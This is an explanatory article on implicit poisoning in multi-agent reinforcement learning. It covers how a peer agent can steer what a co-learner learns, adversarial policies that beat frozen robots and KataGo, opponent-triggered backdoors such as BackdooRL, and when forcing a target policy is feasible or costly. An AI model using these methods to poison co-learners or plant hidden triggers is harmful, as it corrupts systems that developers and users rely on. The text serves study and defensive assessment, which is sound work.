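# Training-time manipulation and implicit poisoning of co-learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

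## How one agent's behaviour becomes another agent's training data

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they may compete, cooperate or interfere with one another. Each agent's experience then depends partly on what the others do, which creates a security problem. Someone who can only choose one agent's actions may still be able to steer what another agent learns. This is called implicit poisoning. "Poisoning" is the usual machine learning term for corrupting a system through the material it learns from, and it is "implicit" here because the attacker does not directly alter the rewards, the observations or the stored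 data.

### A small game

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) tested the methods in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* on Navigation, a game with nine positions that is small enough to work through by hand. At each step, agent 1 and agent 2 pick left or right at the same time. Agent 2 gains 5 if the picks match and loses 5 if they differ. A few positions also carry a fixed bonus, which the arithmetic below leaves out. In most positions, a match also moves the pair in the chosen direction with probability 0.9, while a mismatch sends them to a random position.

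Navigation is a two-player Markov game. Such a game has a set of states (here the nine positions), a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, a reward function for each agent (R1 and R2), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition rule P(s' | s, a1, a2) gives the probability of landing in state s' after the agents take actions a1 and a2 in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and actions.

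An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …. With γ = 0.9, agent 2's return is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 if it matches at every step forever. A best response to agent 1's policy is any policy that earns agent 2 the highest possible return against it. If agent 1 always goes left, then, bonuses aside, agent 2's best response is to always go left too.

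Agent 2 starts without any of this information. A typical learner estimates the return that tends to follow each action in each state, and updates that estimate after every step. It learns only from a log of the state, its own action, the reward and the next state. The log need not include Agent 1's action, even though that action helped determine both the reward and the next state.

### Folding agent 1 into the environment

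Now hold agent 1's policy still. From agent 2's side, agent 1 becomes one more source of chance, like the weather, and agent 2 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its rewards and transitions are averages over what agent 1 might do:

effective reward of a2 in state s = sum over a1 of π1(a1 | s) × R2(s, a1, a2)

effective chance of s' after a2 in state s = sum over a1 of π1(a1 | s) × P(s' | s, a1, a2)

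where π1(a1 | s) is the probability that agent 1 takes action a1 in state s. These averaged rewards and transitions make up agent 2's effective environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result as an exact proposition: with the other policies fixed, the best policy in the averaged problem is precisely a best response to them.

In a single position of Navigation, agent 2's rewards look like this.

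| | Agent 1 goes left | Agent 1 goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 2 goes left | 5 | −5 |
| Agent 2 goes right | −5 | 5 |

Suppose agent 1 goes left with probability p. Going left is worth 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 to agent 2, and going right is worth 5 − 10p. At p = 0.8 the two actions are worth 3 and −3, so agent 2 should go left. At p = 0.3 they are worth −2 and 2, so it should go right, even though the payoff table has not changed. Agent 2's best action changes at p = 0.5, so it reverses if agent 1 shifts from going left 55% of the time to 45%, a change that a few dozen logged moves would not reliably reveal.

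Transitions shift in the same way. If agent 1 goes left 80% of the time, agent 2 gets a dependable move on 80% of its attempts when it picks left and 20% when it picks right, with a random jump on the rest. Agent 1 therefore influences which positions agent 2 visits, and so which parts of the game it learns about. In the full game, agent 2 has to weigh these later consequences along with the immediate reward, so a best response is a property of the whole policy and can't always be read off one table.

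A learner can pick up a poor policy from a partner even when no one is attacking it. Garrido-Merchán works through a cooperative game in which two agents share a payoff and each has three actions. If both pick action 0 they get 10, if both pick action 1 they get 6, and if both pick action 2 they get 4. If one picks 0 and the other picks 1 they get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. When a learner's partner is still exploring at random, the three actions have expected payoffs of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Action 2 looks best, so a pair of independent learners working from such estimates settles on 4 when 10 was available. Action 0 overtakes action 2 only once the partner plays 0 more than about 55% of the time, assuming it splits the rest evenly. A poor policy in a suspicious training run is therefore not enough to establish that someone intended it.

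The proposition holds only if the other agents' policies stay fixed, which they often don't in real training runs. When agent 1 is learning too, the averages shift as its policy changes, so what agent 2 is trying to learn keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán notes that the convergence guarantee of Q-learning, the standard method built on running estimates of return, then no longer applies. Many agents still learn as though the others were fixed, because it is simple, and the literature calls them naive learners. A partner that remembers earlier moves can also respond differently in what looks to agent 2 like the same state. If agent 2 can't observe that memory, its problem becomes partially observable.

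### Three kinds of harm

People use "attack" for quite different outcomes in this setting, and the differences affect what to test. From here on, the attacker is the agent whose behaviour harms another agent, the victim.

One outcome is that the victim scores poorly only while the attacker is present. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues studied victims whose training had finished. A fixed victim turns the game into a single-player problem for the attacker, by the same averaging as above with the roles swapped, and the attacker then searches for behaviour that makes the victim do badly. The victim's policy never changes, so its old score returns when the attacker is removed. A score depends on both players' policies. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a fixed pair of policies earns the first player 6.71, although no policy could guarantee that player more than 4.74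 against an opponent playing its best.

A bad policy that outlasts the attacker is worse. Suppose agent 1 always goes right while agent 2 is training in Navigation. Agent 2 learns to go right, matches agent 1 every time and earns a return of 50. After training, agent 2 meets a normal partner that always goes left. It now loses 5 on every step, for a return of −50, and will keep doing so until someone retrains it. Agent 2's score was excellent during training even though it was learning a bad policy, so this harm is easy to confuse with the opposite one in *Adversarial Policies*, where the victim's score falls but its policy doesn't change.

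The remaining outcome is a backdoor, a harmful response that the victim has learned but shows only after a trigger. In this setting, the trigger can be a particular sequence of the other agent's moves. Without it, the victim plays normally. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that lowers overall performance, which it describes as often immediately evident. That description doesn't fit the Navigation case, where the damage becomes evident only when someone tests the victim with a partner other than the one that taught it. Even that test would probably not reveal a backdoor, since an ordinary partner has no reason to play the trigger.

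### From edited rewards to a misbehaving peer

Researchers studied how to force a learner into a chosen policy before they studied how to do it through a peer. Early work changed only the reward function, including a 2008 paper by Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes that framed the task as teaching. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to transition probabilities. The attacker knows the original environment and has a target policy it wants the victim to adopt. It looks for the smallest change to the rewards, or to the transition probabilities, that makes the target policy outperform every alternative by some margin.

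The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in exactly one state. With nine states and two actions, that leaves nine policies to check instead of 511. For rewards, finding the attack then becomes a tractable optimisation problem that always has a solution, so an attacker who can set rewards to any value can force any policy. Transitions are harder to attack, and some target policies cannot be forced by changing them. The team's longer paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), let the attacker manipulate both rewards and transitions.

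That result depends heavily on the attacker being able to set rewards to any number. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) limited the doctored rewards and asked when the attack still succeeds with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. They found an exact test for linear Markov decision processes, a class of single-agent problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test solves an optimisation problem to find the largest margin by which the attacker could make the target policy beat the others. Such an attack exists if that margin is positive. Otherwise, the environment is what they call intrinsically robust, and it resists the attack even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences. They also tried the test on deep reinforcement learning tasks by first fitting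 a linear approximation to each one. It predicted which approximations would be easy to poison, though they caution that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task.

These attacks all assume that the attacker can alter the victim's rewards or the dynamics of its environment. Mohammadi and colleagues doubted that attackers usually can, because a learner often computes its rewards internally and an outsider cannot rewrite the dynamics of a complicated environment. They instead studied an attacker who controls a peer of the victim. The attacker replaces agent 1's default policy with another one while agent 2, the victim, trains. The attacker tries to make a target policy agent 2's best response while departing as little as possible from agent 1's default. This requires no access to agent 2's training process, as long as agent 2 learns something close to a best response.

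A peer has less influence than a reward editor, so it cannot induce some target policies. In Navigation, a reward editor can make going left worth 1,000, but a peer can only reweight the rewards already in the table. Whatever agent 1 does, going left will never be worth more than 5 or less than −5.

### Where agents learn from one another

The oldest setting is self-play, in which an agent improves by playing copies of itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) traces the method from the backgammon program TD-Gammon through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It then applies the method to a language model, which learns to reason by playing competitive language games. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot soccer policy that learned in simulation against recent versions of itself. In pure self-play, every opponent descends from the learner, so an outsider has no obvious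 way to influence the training data. That risk arises when developers add agents from elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers routinely download ready-made agents to train against or alongside. They cite more than 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, a public repository. That figure counts models of every kind, so it shows how readily people run other people's models but is little evidence of how many train a learner against an agent someone else made.

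A more direct case comes from language models. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two or more models at the same time on problems with no answer key. Each model samples several answers to a problem and earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with another model's majority answer and 0 otherwise. The models share no parameters, so these rewards are the only link between them. Average scores across seven text benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 7.9% over the starting models.

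Here one agent's behaviour sets the other's rewards rather than just influencing them. Suppose a problem has two candidate answers and the marking model chooses between them by majority vote over three samples. If that model is right 60% of the time, its majority is right about 65% of the time, and the learner earns more by answering correctly. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and the learner earns more for the wrong answer. The incentive reverses at 50% accuracy, as it did in Navigation. Yang and colleagues rely on the models making different mistakes, so they mix model families. Their models were all cooperative, so the experiment shows that one model's behaviour can shape another's training but doesn't test what a hostile participant could do.

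Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this happens inside the large AI companies. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the public record up to May 2026 and found that the clearest account of such training was for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, the model that assigns work, to direct up to 100 sub-agents. OpenAI and Anthropic document products that run several agents in parallel, but in the material Zhang reviewed, neither discloses whether it trains the agents to coordinate.

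## Telling attacks on frozen victims from attacks on learning victims

Investigators of a suspected attack should first establish whether the victim was still updating its policy when it met the attacker. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) distinguish training-time attacks, which try to make the victim learn a policy of the attacker's choosing, from test-time attacks, which try to make a finished agent perform badly. They think agents are arguably more vulnerable once deployed, since outsiders often cannot interfere with training. That is reasonable if an attacker would have to break into the developer's servers, but the argument is weaker if the developer has downloaded the attacker's agent and included it in training.

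The assessor then needs to know what the attacker could read. A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box one, can read the victim's weights. In all eight earlier attacks that Andam and colleagues compared, the attacker could see at least the agents' observations and actions. One of their own two attacks collects only observations, and 1,000 time steps of them can be enough. The other reads nothing and adds a preset pattern of small errors to what each teammate sees, so that the team disagrees about where things are. Little or no read access is therefore a weak reason to rule an attacker out.

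What the attacker can change matters more for classification. Andam and colleagues' attacker alters the victims' observations. Others alter messages, rewards or the victim's weights. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes a less familiar attack, which removes some of the actions available to a self-play agent. The victims did not recover with longer training. In implicit poisoning, the attacker controls only its own agent's actions.

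More people can have write access to a run's training data than its description suggests. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, learns by self-play, but outsiders can still supply training data because volunteers' computers generate the games. In one week of autumn 2026, 62 volunteers uploaded about 408,000 training games, and one account supplied 38% of them. A volunteer who doctored uploads would be poisoning the data directly, which is a different threat from a misbehaving opponent and requires different checks. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

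Last comes the attacker's goal, because a test that reveals general failure can miss a target policy or a backdoor.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

*Adversarial Policies* is the standard example of an attacker that controls only its own actions and faces a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues used games between simulated robots, including You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Another team had already trained the victims by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attacker could sample the victim's actions without limit but could not see the victim's weights. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, with a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

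The resulting blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed typical value. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of the time against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, and had no real ability to block.

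Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have had the same effect, using opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, but 30 to 50% in a penalty shootout, so the evidence that the attack needs a specially crafted opponent is weaker there.

The attack sometimes failed. In sumo a player loses by falling, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. Two body shapes are weak evidence for that explanation, and a four-legged robot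 is presumably harder to topple anyway.

Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play normal opponents. Mixing normal games into the retraining helped, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first attacker had. There was some progress, since the new attackers had to trip the runner physically instead of just confusing it.

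### Superhuman Go programs

The robots weren't very good at their games, so stronger players might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is superhuman at roughly 64 or more. The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It used that access to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves.

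An attacker could beat KataGo just by being better at Go, so Wang and colleagues looked for three results together: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and ordinary humans beat the attacker. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained another attacker.

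This second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Human amateurs beat both attackers.

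The attack did not depend much on access to the particular victim. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

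Playing strength does not guarantee robustness outside Go either. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although that result rests on one training run per defence.

### Where the Go defences stand

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network playing at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

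Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the victim then trained against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team trained new attackers against each defended program.

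| Defence | New attacker's method | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
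| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But the attacker of a frozen victim moves last, so the defender has to fix every weakness before training stops, while the attacker needs to find only one. Training the attacker that won 81% took less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim.

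In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, KataGo's developer gave a plausible explanation of why the weaknesses are so hard to fix. Rings come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on their size, their contents and how much room each group has left. They seldom arise in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to them. A given attacker probably stumbles on one or two varieties and exploits those, leaving the rest undiscovered. On this account, the weakness exists because self-play produced too few examples, not because anyone planted it.

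*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging architectural result. When they alternated convolutional and transformer layers, the ring attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, without training an attacker against the new network, and KataGo's first defence also passed that kind of test.

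*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives another reason to require fresh attackers. It studies single agents whose observations an attacker distorts, and finds that the attacker settings that most damage one defence are mostly different from those that most damage another. The evaluation therefore ran 2,328 attackers against each agent. It also found that an agent with a good average score could still fail catastrophically against a few attackers.

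KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. The first official release to support them came out on 29 July, and the main training run began switching to them on 25 August. Transformers are now KataGo's strongest networks. There seems to be no published attempt to train an attacker against them, but Tseng and colleagues' result with a vision transformer gives little reason to expect the new architecture alone to solve the problem.

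### Attackers that only stand nearby

All these attackers were the victim's opponents. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained bystanders, which take no part in the victim's task but share its surroundings, like another car on the same road. A bystander usually can't see the victim's reward, so they rewarded it for visible signs of trouble, such as damage to the victim or delay in its task. A network with memory estimated this reward from the part of the scene the bystander could see.

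The attacks reportedly reduced the victims' win rate by 87 to 96% on four maps of the combat game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. These results give an assessor reason to suspect more agents. But because every agent outside the attacking party was frozen, they don't show that a bystander can lastingly change what a learning victim learns.

### Two optimisation problems

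Write π1 for the attacker's policy, π2 for the victim's, and L(π1) for the policy the victim ends up with after training alongside π1. The two kinds of attacker are solving different problems:

frozen victim: choose π1 to maximise harm(π1, π2), where π2 stays the same whatever π1 is

learning victim: choose π1 to maximise harm(L(π1)), where the victim's policy depends on π1

An attacker facing a frozen victim aims to cause harm while the attacker is present, whereas an attacker facing a learning victim aims to cause harm through what the victim learns, which may occur after the attacker has left. Mohammadi and colleagues study a peer attack on a learning victim.

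The solutions can be quite different even in Navigation, the matching game from the previous section. Again without the bonuses, if a frozen victim always goes left, the attacker should always go right, which holds the victim's return to −50. If that victim is learning instead, the same attack raises its return to 50, as the earlier example showed.

An attacker with a fixed policy that only wants a learning victim to score badly can do no better than flip a fair coin at every step. Both of the victim's actions are then worth 0, and any bias toward one side would give the victim something to exploit. Once the victim has adapted, the worst return this attacker can impose is therefore 0, compared with −50 for the frozen victim. An attacker that keeps changing its behaviour could do more damage to a slow learner. If the goal is lasting damage, the attacker should instead go right every time and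 accept the victim's good score during training.

The ring attack therefore works only in games that the attacker plays against KataGo, whereas an attack on training can keep affecting the victim after training ends and the attacker leaves.

Attacks on learning victims, however, take more compute to develop. Against a frozen victim, an attacker can practise on a copy for as long as its compute allows. The ring attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days. Against a learning victim, the attacker can't see L(π1) without running the victim's training, and KataGo's training had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days. Trial and error at that scale would require that much compute for each attempt. An attacker would realistically have to practise on a smaller learner, or know enough about the game and the victim's learning method to predict the outcome, and it might then get only one chance at the real run.

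In the robot and Go experiments, retraining protected a frozen victim against the attacker it had trained with but left it open to the next one. For a victim that learned from the attacker, the effect of retraining depends on which agents take part. If the attacker's agent is still there, more training exposes the victim further. With ordinary partners, going right in Navigation lowers the victim's reward, so retraining tends to undo the damage. This complicates Tseng and colleagues' suggestion to keep updating a deployed victim while attackers probe it. Such updating might well stop the ring attack, but it would also turn a frozen victim into a learning one.

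### A backdoor that an opponent's behaviour sets off

Ordinary retraining has much less opportunity to correct the damage when it is a backdoor. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) built one into simulated robots of the same family that Gleave and colleagues had attacked. It assumes that a user pays for or downloads an agent trained by a malicious developer. The developer makes one policy that plays to win and another that loses as quickly as possible, then trains a single network with memory to imitate the losing policy after a trigger and the winning policy otherwise. The trigger is something an opponent does, which in the main experiments was standing still for a short time.

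In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 49.9% of matches without the trigger and 17.0% with it. Across four games, the trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In a race between humanoid robots, it cut the victim's wins from 47.1% to 9.9% and its losses from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most triggered matches ended in a draw. The victim was not fully disguised in sumo, where it won 28.1% of untriggered matches, compared with 35.5% for a clean agent.

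Wang, Javed and colleagues then retrained the victims on 1,000 normal games. Win rates under the trigger partly recovered in three of the four games, for example from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass, but fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the fourth, the humanoid race. Further retraining changed almost nothing. They suspect retraining helps so little because the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal play, so the victim gets little practice at responding to it properly.

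In BackdooRL, the attacker trains the victim directly. The attack is easy to mistake for implicit poisoning because an opponent's ordinary-looking behaviour triggers the harm. The attacker controls everything during training but only one opponent's actions afterwards, so an assessor has to examine the attacker's control at each stage separately.

Kiourti and colleagues published an earlier attack, TrojDRL, in 2020. It targets agents that play Atari games. According to Wang, Javed and colleagues, the attacker has to alter the agent's observations directly, which is feasible when the observation is a picture on a screen. On a road, an attacker can drive into another car's camera view but can't make a landmark disappear.

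The table compares these two with three attacks explained in later sections: cheap talk, peer control (the problem Mohammadi and colleagues study), and the supply-chain backdoor of Liu and colleagues. In cheap talk, the attacker sends messages that have no effect on the task. In the supply-chain backdoor, a ready-made agent teaches the victim, through play, to respond to a trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker must control while the victim trains | What it must control to cause harm later | Implicit poisoning? |
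| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojDRL | At least the victim's observations | The victim's observations | No |
| BackdooRL | The victim's whole training process | An opponent's actions | No |
| Cheap talk | Messages that the victim sees | Nothing for lasting poor play; the messages again to steer the victim | Only if sending messages is an ordinary action in the environment |
| Peer control | One peer's actions | Nothing | Yes |
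| Supply-chain backdoor | The actions of an agent that the developer trains the victim with | The actions of an agent that meets the victim | Yes |

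## Working out whether a peer's behaviour can force a chosen policy

An attacker who controls a peer can change what the victim experiences, but only in ways the game allows. An assessor should check whether any behaviour open to the peer could have made the bad policy worth learning, and how far that behaviour would have had to depart from normal, before blaming the peer. Mohammadi and colleagues combine both questions in one optimisation problem. One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand.

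### A matching game

The peer plays a or b. The victim can play a, play b or do nothing. It earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing, where r is between 0 and 1. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim should play a too. The attacker wants the victim to learn to do nothing.

Suppose the attacker has the peer play a with probability p. Playing a is then worth p to the victim, playing b is worth 1 − p, and doing nothing is worth r. At least one of a and b is always worth 0.5 or more, so the peer cannot make doing nothing beat both by a margin ε unless r is at least 0.5 + ε. If it is, any p from 1 − r + ε to r − ε works, and the closest of these to the default is p = r − ε.

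The attack's cost is the total change in the peer's action probabilities. The probability of a falls by 1 − r + ε and the probability of b rises by the same amount, so the cost is 2(1 − r + ε). When the default peer returns, the victim still does nothing and earns r, although playing a would earn it 1. With ε = 0.1, the results are:

| r | Cheapest p | Cost of the attack | Victim's later loss per round |
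| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | None works | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In this game, more harmful attacks have a higher attack cost, and the attacker can make the victim lose at most 0.5 − ε per round. But the attack doesn't show in the victim's score, because doing nothing earns r both during and after it. In Navigation, by contrast, the score collapsed once the victim met a normal partner.

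The peer also has to randomise between a and b, because if it always plays one of them, the victim's best response is to match it. Randomising makes the attack easy to spot here, since the default peer never plays b. Even at p = 0.85, the chance of seeing no b in 20 rounds is only about 4%. If the default peer already mixed its moves, a shift of the same cost could take hundreds of rounds to confirm, so cost is only a rough guide to how noticeable an attack would be.

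Someone who could edit the victim's rewards would face none of these limits. They could raise r to 1 + ε, whatever its original value, without changing the peer's behaviour.

### The general problem

Most games have many states, and the attacker has to get the victim's action right in every state it will reach. Mohammadi and colleagues write the problem like this:

choose π1 to minimise Cost(π1, π1⁰), subject to Optε(π1) ⊆ Π†(π1)

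- π1⁰ is the peer's default policy, and π1 is the policy the attacker has it follow instead.
- π2† is the target policy, which names a single action for each state.
- ρ(π1, π2) is the victim's return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single step. The return of 50 in Navigation becomes 5.
- Optε(π1) is the set of deterministic policies whose ρ against π1 is less than ε below the best possible.
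- Π†(π1) is the set of policies that agree with π2† in every visited state, meaning every state the victim would reach by following the target against π1.
- The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

So every policy a reasonably good learner might end up with must match the target in the visited states. Equivalently, the target must earn at least ε more than any deterministic policy that departs from it in a visited state.

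ε stands for how sloppy the victim is. A sloppy learner may stop at a policy that is slightly worse than the best one, so the attacker needs a larger margin to be sure of the result. This means that attackers and assessors should choose ε differently. An attacker who wants a guarantee should overestimate it. An assessor who wants to know whether an attack could have worked should try values close to zero. In the matching game with r = 0.55, no attack is guaranteed to work at ε = 0.1. But if the peer flips a fair coin, doing nothing is still the best action by 0.05, and a careful learner would find it.

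The margin applies to the whole return, so it is harder to achieve in states the victim seldom visits. Departing from the target in one state reduces the return by the loss per visit multiplied by the discounted share of time the victim spends there. In Navigation, suppose the target is always going right and ε = 0.05, the default used by Mohammadi and colleagues. In a position that takes up a ninth of the victim's time, going right has to be better by 0.45 per visit. Ignoring what happens later, the peer can achieve that by going right about 52% of the time. In a position that takes up 1% of the victim's time, the advantage has to be 5 per visit, and the peer has to go right 75% of the time.

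There seems to be a misprint in the paper's cost formula. It adds up the changes in action probabilities within each state, and then combines the states:

as printed: Cost = (sum over s of (sum over a1 of |π1(a1 | s) − π1⁰(a1 | s)|)^(1/k))^k

probably intended: Cost = (sum over s of (sum over a1 of |π1(a1 | s) − π1⁰(a1 | s)|)^k)^(1/k)

Here k is at least 1 (the paper calls it p). The second version is the standard norm, and the paper's search algorithm and proofs both use it. The two versions agree when k = 1, but if k = 2 and the peer changes by 1 in each of four states, the printed formula gives 16 and the standard one gives 2.

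### Why no quick test covers every game

Checking whether a particular peer policy π1 forces the target policy is fairly easy. If the victim keeps reaching every state whichever policy it follows, the assessor only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state, much as in the single-agent case. In other games, one departure from the target can take the victim into states the target would never reach, so the check also has to assume that the victim plays as well as possible from there.

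Finding a peer policy π1 that works is harder, because changing π1 changes both the reward the victim receives in each state and how often the victim visits that state. The victim's return depends on the product of these two quantities, so a change that produces the chosen behaviour in one state can undo it in another.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any attack exists. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about variables that can be true or false. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x1 or x2 or not-x3", and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one item in every clause true. They turn each such puzzle into a game:

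1. The game picks one of the clauses at random.
2. The peer picks one of the three items in that clause, for example x1 or not-x3.
3. The victim either ends the game or moves on to a position belonging to that variable. There, the peer's action decides whether the victim earns slightly more than 1 or slightly less than 0.

The target policy is to move on after a plain variable and to end the game after a negated one. Ending the game after x1 is worth as much as a reward of 1 in the variable's position, so the victim will move on only if the average reward in that position is above 1. Ending the game after not-x1 gives a reward of 0, so the victim will end it only if the average reward in the same position is below 0. Because the peer has a single policy in that position, the average can't be both above 1 and below 0. The peer therefore can't force the target policy if it picks x1 in one clause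 and not-x1 in another. It has to pick an item from every clause without contradicting itself, which is exactly what solving the puzzle requires.

A method that decided every attack problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. That would prove P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

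It doesn't follow that the attack problem takes exponential time. People used to draw such conclusions from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 to a power that grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables. The algorithm doesn't give attackers a faster method either, because the proof turns puzzles into games, not the reverse.

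NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so it gives little protection to any particular training run. It may even hinder the assessor more than the attacker, because an attacker needs to find only one policy that works and can check it easily, while an assessor who wants to clear a peer has to show that no policy works.

Some related attacks are easier to compute. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a player that lies about its own reward function to a victim that reasons about what a rational opponent would do. For a given lie, they can compute the attacker's best worst-case policy in polynomial time. They can also find the best lie efficiently, but only among fake reward functions that would give the attacker a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the victim does.

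### What an attack has to cost

Mohammadi and colleagues proved a lower limit on the cost of any successful attack:

Cost ≥ (1 − γ)/2 × G / (Rmax + γ × Vmax)

G is the most the victim could gain per visit by departing from the target in one state while the peer behaves normally, counting only states that the target reaches whatever the peer does. Rmax is the size of the largest reward. Vmax is the size of the largest return, from any starting state, when the victim follows the target and the peer behaves normally. The limit rises with G, so a target that is worse for the victim when the peer behaves normally is harder to force, as in the matching game.

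But the limit can be far too low to be useful, so an assessor shouldn't read a low limit as a sign that a low-cost attack exists. In the matching game with r = 0.7, G is 0.3 and the largest reward is 1. There is only one round, so γ is 0, and the formula gives 0.15, while the minimum attack cost is 0.8. The gap is wider in navigation. With γ = 0.9 and the position bonuses left out, the victim's return is −50 if it always goes right while the default peer always goes left. Switching to left in one position gains the victim 10 per visit, so the limit is 0.05 × 10 / (5 + 45) = 0.01. The real cost is more than 1, because the peer has to go right more than half the time in at least one position. Otherwise, the victim would do at least as well by always going left.

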